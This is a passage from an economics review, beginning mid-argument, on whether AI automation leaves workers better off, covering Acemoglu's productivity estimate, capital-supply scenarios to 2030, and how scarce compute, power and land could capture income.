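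Each unit of compute is worth the same amount, $A$, however much compute there is. In the weak-links models, human tasks limit the value of extra machines, but when compute can do all the essential tasks, firms can avoid this limit by spreading each new unit across them. Output then grows as fast as compute, or faster if AI also does scientific research, but it explodes only if compute does.

Labor's share of income can be no larger than the human part of all compute:

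$$\frac{\sum_s c_s H_s}{Q + \sum_s c_s H_s}$$

Restrepo estimates the computing power of all human brains by multiplying the world's population by the power of one brain, which he puts at between $10^{15}$ and $10^{18}$ operations a second. He cites an estimate that total compute could one day reach $10^{54}$, which would make labor's share of income far too small to measure.

For the coming decades, it is more useful to compare the computing power of AI chips with that of human brains. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers at $10^{15}$ operations each, and that this capacity doubles every ten months. Eight billion people have 800 times as much computing power. At that pace, the chips would catch up in about 8 years, or 16 years if matching a brain takes $10^{18}$ operations. Until then, the formula puts almost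 no limit on labor's share. Once the chips catch up, it caps the share at 50 percent, and the cap would drop to 10 percent less than three years later. This assumes that software can do all human work as efficiently as a brain and that the doubling continues, and either assumption could easily fail.

### Whether workers end up better off

Restrepo also argues that total wages will be higher than they were before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would earn the old wages. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, so these workers must already be producing, and earning, at least that much where they are.

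Restrepo's argument is about total wages, so some groups of workers can still lose. It also requires constant returns to scale and no scarce inputs other than labor and compute. In Trammell and Korinek's model, robots can lower wages because capital is scarce too. Workers who moved to the zone would need equipment and would have to outbid the robot sector for capital. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails when other resources are scarce, but he shows that the total of wages and income from those resources would still rise.

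If compute is scarce during the transition to full automation, total wages rise smoothly, although workers in a given occupation see their pay fall for a while whenever machines take over one of their tasks. If firms have plenty of compute and are waiting for better algorithms, wages jump up and down. Workers whose skills are the last obstacle to automation earn a large premium, then lose it abruptly when machines can do their final task.

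Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers are sure to gain from full automation. Restrepo compares it with a world without compute, but today's economy is already partly automated. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Restrepo's proof also depends on workers earning their marginal product, and the owners of AI could gain enough political power to change how the economy pays people.

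They also question the assumption that compute will keep growing. The yearly improvement in microprocessors fell from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent by 2018. If chips and algorithms stop getting more efficient, more compute will cost proportionally more money, and automating many jobs may never be profitable. A computer vision study they cite estimated that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. These are strong reasons to doubt the timing, but they count against the end state only if compute stops growing before it becomes cheap enough to replace people.

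Thompson and colleagues also object that no amount of compute could replace work that has value because people do it, such as professional sport. But this objection ends up strengthening Restrepo's case, because they point out that compute only has to do enough tasks for output to keep growing without the rest.

### Where the two answers part

Economists on both sides can agree that tasks are strong complements. Restrepo's result holds for any production function with constant returns, including one in which the elasticity between tasks is 0.3. Who receives the income depends on whether any essential task stays human. If one does, its price keeps rising and the income goes to the people who do it. If none does, complementarity no longer helps workers, because machines can supply every task.

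This also limits what economists can learn from Nordhaus's tests. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is low today because machines can't do some tasks. Once machines can do every task, capital and labor become perfect substitutes, so economists can't use an elasticity below 1 in past data to predict whether that change is coming.

Even a task that only people can do might not protect wages. Suppose machines can do 90 percent of tasks, but machine capacity can only match the work of five times the labor force. The remaining 10 percent of tasks can't employ everyone, so some people do work that machines can also do, and competition holds all wages down to what a machine earns. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the task model, machine capacity has to reach nine times the labor force before the tasks only people can do pay more than that.

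People would also have to keep spending a steady share of their growing income on human work. Korinek expects some demand to survive in childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. Thompson and colleagues note that people spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer, which could favor human work. But Trammell and Korinek point out that people still buy horses and sailboats, which now make up a tiny part of the economy.

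## Whether scarce compute, energy and land can capture the income

Full automation would send income to capital, but some kinds of capital could earn far more than others. The extra income from scarcity lasts only until supply catches up. A data center takes a year or two to build, new power supplies and factories can take a decade, and the supply of land is fixed.

### Acemoglu's estimate for the next ten years

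Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. The MIT economist first circulated the paper in 2024. He relied on Hulten's theorem, which implies that a small fall in the cost of some tasks raises the whole economy's productivity by a simple product:

$$\text{TFP gain} \approx \text{share of GDP in affected tasks} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

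Based on ratings of what GPT-4 could do, about 20 percent of work is within AI's reach. A study of computer vision suggested that automation would pay for itself in 23 percent of that work, which leaves 4.6 percent of GDP. In experiments, AI reduced labor costs by a little under 30 percent. Labor is about half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by a little over 14 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by that saving gives about 0.66 percent. Acemoglu then lowered the figure to 0.53 percent because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success.

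GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity makes new machines worth buying. If firms invest until the return on capital is back at its old level, GDP rises by the TFP gain divided by the labor share. With a labor share of 60 percent, a TFP gain of 0.66 percent raises GDP by 1.1 percent. Automation also directly increases demand for machines, which can raise GDP further. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent and a GDP gain of 1 to 1.5 percent.

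Acemoglu also predicts that AI will widen the gap between capital and labor income. If machines fully took over the 4.6 percent of tasks, wages worth more than 2 percent of GDP would go to the machines' owners, over three times the productivity gain. This is an upper limit because in the experiments AI mostly helped workers rather than replacing them.

The ratings and most of the experiments date from around 2023, when AI mainly answered questions and wrote short pieces of text and code. Acemoglu told Fortune that huge gains would require something close to AGI. But even without AGI, the formula's estimate rises whenever AI can do more tasks or do them more cheaply, so a ten-year forecast shouldn't hold AI at its 2023 level.

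Later estimates are higher, though not always because AI has improved. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, used the same formula and got a TFP gain of 1.5 percent by 2035, mainly by counting 40 percent of GDP as exposed to AI. Both economists used the same ratings, but Acemoglu left out tasks where AI could do 50 to 90 percent of the work, because the raters had scored them 0.5 and he read that as 50 percent.

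Three OECD economists, Filippucci, Gal and Schief, combined Acemoglu's method with projections of how fast firms will adopt AI. They estimated 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year, according to the abstract in himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025). The AI company Anthropic estimated in January 2026 that AI could add 1.8 points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 points after allowing for failed tasks and new bottlenecks. *AI Economics* (2026) points out that Acemoglu and Anthropic both start with just under a fifth of the wage bill. Acemoglu then keeps only the 23 percent of that share where automation pays, while Anthropic keeps all of it, reasoning that people who already use AI for a task have decided it's worth the cost.

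### When the supply of capital is slow

How workers and owners divide these gains depends on how quickly the capital stock can grow. Korinek, Jones and colleagues work out the division up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026.

Their model uses the elasticity of capital supply, which is the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the rent on capital rises by 1 percent. Under competition, a fall in costs has to end up as either higher wages or higher rent on capital. To a first approximation,

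$$s_L \, \Delta w + s_K \, \Delta r = \Delta \text{TFP}$$

where $\Delta w$ and $\Delta r$ are the percentage changes in the wage and in the rent on a unit of capital, and $s_L$ and $s_K$ are the labor and capital shares. If investors supply any amount of capital at the usual return, the rent doesn't change and the whole gain goes to wages. If capital grows slowly, the rent rises and leaves less for workers.

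In the middle of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks by 2030, firms use it for 40 percent of that work, and it lowers the cost of that work by about 36 percent. This raises TFP by about 3 percent. If the supply of capital were perfectly elastic, wages would be 5.5 percent higher than without AI. They instead assume a supply elasticity of 3, so the rent on capital rises by 4.6 percent. This absorbs 1.8 points of the TFP gain, leaving wages only 1.9 percent higher. By their approximate formula, wages in this scenario would be lower than without AI if the elasticity were below about 1.3.

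### What moves the labor share by 2030

AI changes the labor share in three ways in this model. When machines take over tasks, the payment for those tasks moves from workers to owners, although new tasks for workers offset part of the loss. The weak-links effect helps workers, because the tasks they keep take a larger share of spending. But if capital is slow to expand, higher rents make machine tasks more expensive, and since tasks are complements, spending shifts back toward them. Their approximate formulas give these sizes for the middle scenario:

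| Effect | Change in the labor share |
|---|---|
| Machines take over tasks, minus new tasks for workers | −4.0 points |
| Remaining human tasks become relatively expensive | +1.2 points |
| Rent on capital rises | −0.9 points |

In the exact solution, the labor share falls from 60 to 56.1 percent. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and creates no new tasks for people. GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI, and the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Workers' total income is almost the same as without AI, so owners of capital receive nearly all of the increase. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher, partly because the scenario leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

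Korinek and colleagues also reran the scenarios with other elasticities. The wages below are relative to an economy without AI, and they differ slightly from those in the earlier example because they account for unemployment and the effect of new ideas.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Wage, middle scenario | Labor share, middle | Wage, extreme scenario | Labor share, extreme | Net return on capital, extreme |
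|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6% | 55.1% | −9.2% | 41.2% | 10.3% |
| 3 | +2.1% | 56.1% | +9.7% | 45.2% | 8.3% |
| 6 | +3.7% | 56.5% | +18.3% | 46.9% | 7.5% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | 57.0% | +30.1% | 49.1% | 6.5% |

Scarcity has a large effect on wages but a smaller one on the labor share. Even when investors supply unlimited capital at the usual 6.5 percent return, the labor share falls to 49 percent in the extreme scenario. Owners earn no more on each dollar of capital, but they own 82 percent more capital than they would without AI. Automation therefore accounts for about 11 of the 15 points that labor loses, and the slow supply of capital for the other 4. At an elasticity of 3, the part of the return above 6.5 percent gives owners about 7 percent of national income. The scarcity rent is smaller, because some investors would not have supplied more capital without the higher return.

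The model doesn't separate compute from other capital, so an AI chip and an office building earn the same return. This makes the elasticity of 3 hard to judge. Korinek and colleagues chose this fairly high value because investors around the world finance compute and builders can add it in a year or two, but the model applies that value to all capital. The model also leaves out that people who expect to be much richer soon want a higher return to save. Korinek and colleagues say this effect could raise the return on capital substantially.

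### Who keeps the rent on scarce compute and power

Official statistics can't show how much income from AI goes to compute either. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, note that the US national accounts have no line item for AI's economic impact.

In the earlier server example, a shortage raised the annual rent on a $100,000 server from $33,000 to $60,000. Suppose the five largest cloud companies spent all of the $755 billion they may invest in 2026 on American servers at $100,000 each. The same shortage would then bring them about $200 billion a year in scarcity rent, or roughly two-thirds of 1 percent of US GDP, which would barely change the capital share.

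The cloud companies might not keep this money, because the chipmaker can raise its prices. If cloud companies expect the shortage to last two years and want an 8 percent return, they will pay up to about $148,000 for the server. At that price, the chipmaker captures the entire rent and the cloud company earns only an ordinary return.

The chipmaker may in turn need memory chips that are even scarcer, and the finished server needs electricity. If there are more servers than the power supply can run, the rent moves to the owners of power plants and of sites that already have a grid connection. Households would also pay more for electricity, and phone makers more for memory, because they compete with data centers for both.

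A shortage of chips is unlikely to last long unless demand keeps accelerating. Trammell and Korinek cite a ten-month doubling time for the capacity of Nvidia's chips. At that rate, demand at a given price has to grow by about 130 percent a year just to keep rents from falling. Power could stay scarce for longer. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, allows roughly a decade for power, factories, construction and the other slow parts of an AI boom, though this figure is a judgment rather than a measurement.

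Market power can last after the shortage ends. The most profitable price for a dominant company is

$$\text{price} = \text{cost} \times \frac{e}{e-1}$$

where $e$ is the percentage of sales it loses when it raises its price by 1 percent. If a server costs $33,000 a year to provide, $60,000 is the best price when $e$ is about 2.2. If rival chips make it easier for customers to switch and $e$ rises to 5, the best price falls to about $41,000, and the profit per server drops from $27,000 to about $8,000. Market power therefore lasts as long as customers have few alternatives, however many factories exist.

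A company's high profit could come from scarcity or from market power. It is probably a scarcity rent if the company is expanding as fast as it can and still has customers waiting. Market power is more likely if the company could expand but doesn't. According to Lichtenberg, Acemoglu wants economists to pay more attention to the growth of corporate power and monopoly. The scenarios for 2030 leave this out because they assume perfect competition.

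### Land and other fixed factors

Nobody can build more land, so its owners face no competition from new supply. As Trammell and Korinek recount, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 2019 that even after full automation, a factor in fixed supply, such as land, eventually limits output if it strongly complements machines. Its share of income then rises toward 100 percent as machines multiply.

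Suppose landowners start with 5 percent of income and technology stays the same. The table shows what happens as machines and labor together increase, for two values of the elasticity of substitution between them and land.

| Increase in machines and labor | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Landowners' share | Output, elasticity 1 | Landowners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 10 | × 6.9 | 34% | × 8.9 | 5% |
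| × 100 | × 16.8 | 84% | × 79 | 5% |
| × 1,000 | × 19.6 | 98% | × 708 | 5% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output can never grow more than twentyfold, and landowners end up with nearly all of it.

Trammell and Korinek focus on an elasticity of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case. They think resources are unlikely to impose a hard limit soon, but that it would be optimistic to expect no drag at all. Landowners then keep 5 percent, the capital share rises from 33 to 95 percent, and the labor share falls toward zero. Since capital grows as fast as output in the long run, the growth rate of output $g_Y$ depends on the growth rate of technology $g_A$:

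$$g_Y = g_A + 0.95\,g_Y \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_Y = 20\,g_A$$

If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent a year. Landowners' income grows at the same rate, so they become very rich even though their share of output stays small.

Land makes the outlook for wages worse. When machines and people are perfect substitutes, a worker earns what a machine earns for the same work. In the long run, the return on machines settles at the level savers require, so wages stagnate if technology improves machines and people equally. If it improves only machines, each machine does more work for the same return, so the pay for a given amount of work falls. If machines improved by 5 percent a year, wages would halve in about 14 years.

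If machines and people are imperfect substitutes, wages can still grow. Trammell and Korinek show that when only machines improve, wages rise if

$$\rho < 1 - \text{land share}$$

where $\rho$ is the exponent in the CES function that combines capital and labor. With a land share of 5 percent, wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 20. If the land share were 20 percent, the elasticity would have to be below 5. A small land share therefore hurts wages only if machines are extremely close substitutes for people.

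The fixed factor could also be a skill that few people have and others can't learn. The income that the model assigns to land would then go to the workers who have that skill. David Hémous and Morten Olsen use a similar model to explain why automation has increased wage inequality.

### How far off a resource limit is

Trammell and Korinek give three reasons why a hard limit on natural resources is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and their share isn't noticeably rising. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. The rare-earth metals in electronics are common in the Earth's crust, though at low concentrations, so people can extract more with enough energy.

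Resources' low share of income is some evidence that they aren't strong complements to everything else. If they were, their share should have risen as the economy grew, unless better farming and mining offset their scarcity. But this evidence comes from an economy that has never grown by 20 percent a year, and more recent work hasn't settled the question. Latham-Proença writes that the size of an AI boom depends partly on whether land, energy or materials become limits, but has no credible estimate of how quickly a fully automated economy could reproduce its robots, mines and power systems.

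The comparison with sunlight is less reassuring at high growth rates. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would take about 430 years to increase 5,000-fold and match all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface. Latham-Proença's main scenario uses a growth rate of 18 percent after full automation, taken from simulations by Korinek and Suh. If energy use grew that fast, it would reach the same level in a little over 50 years.
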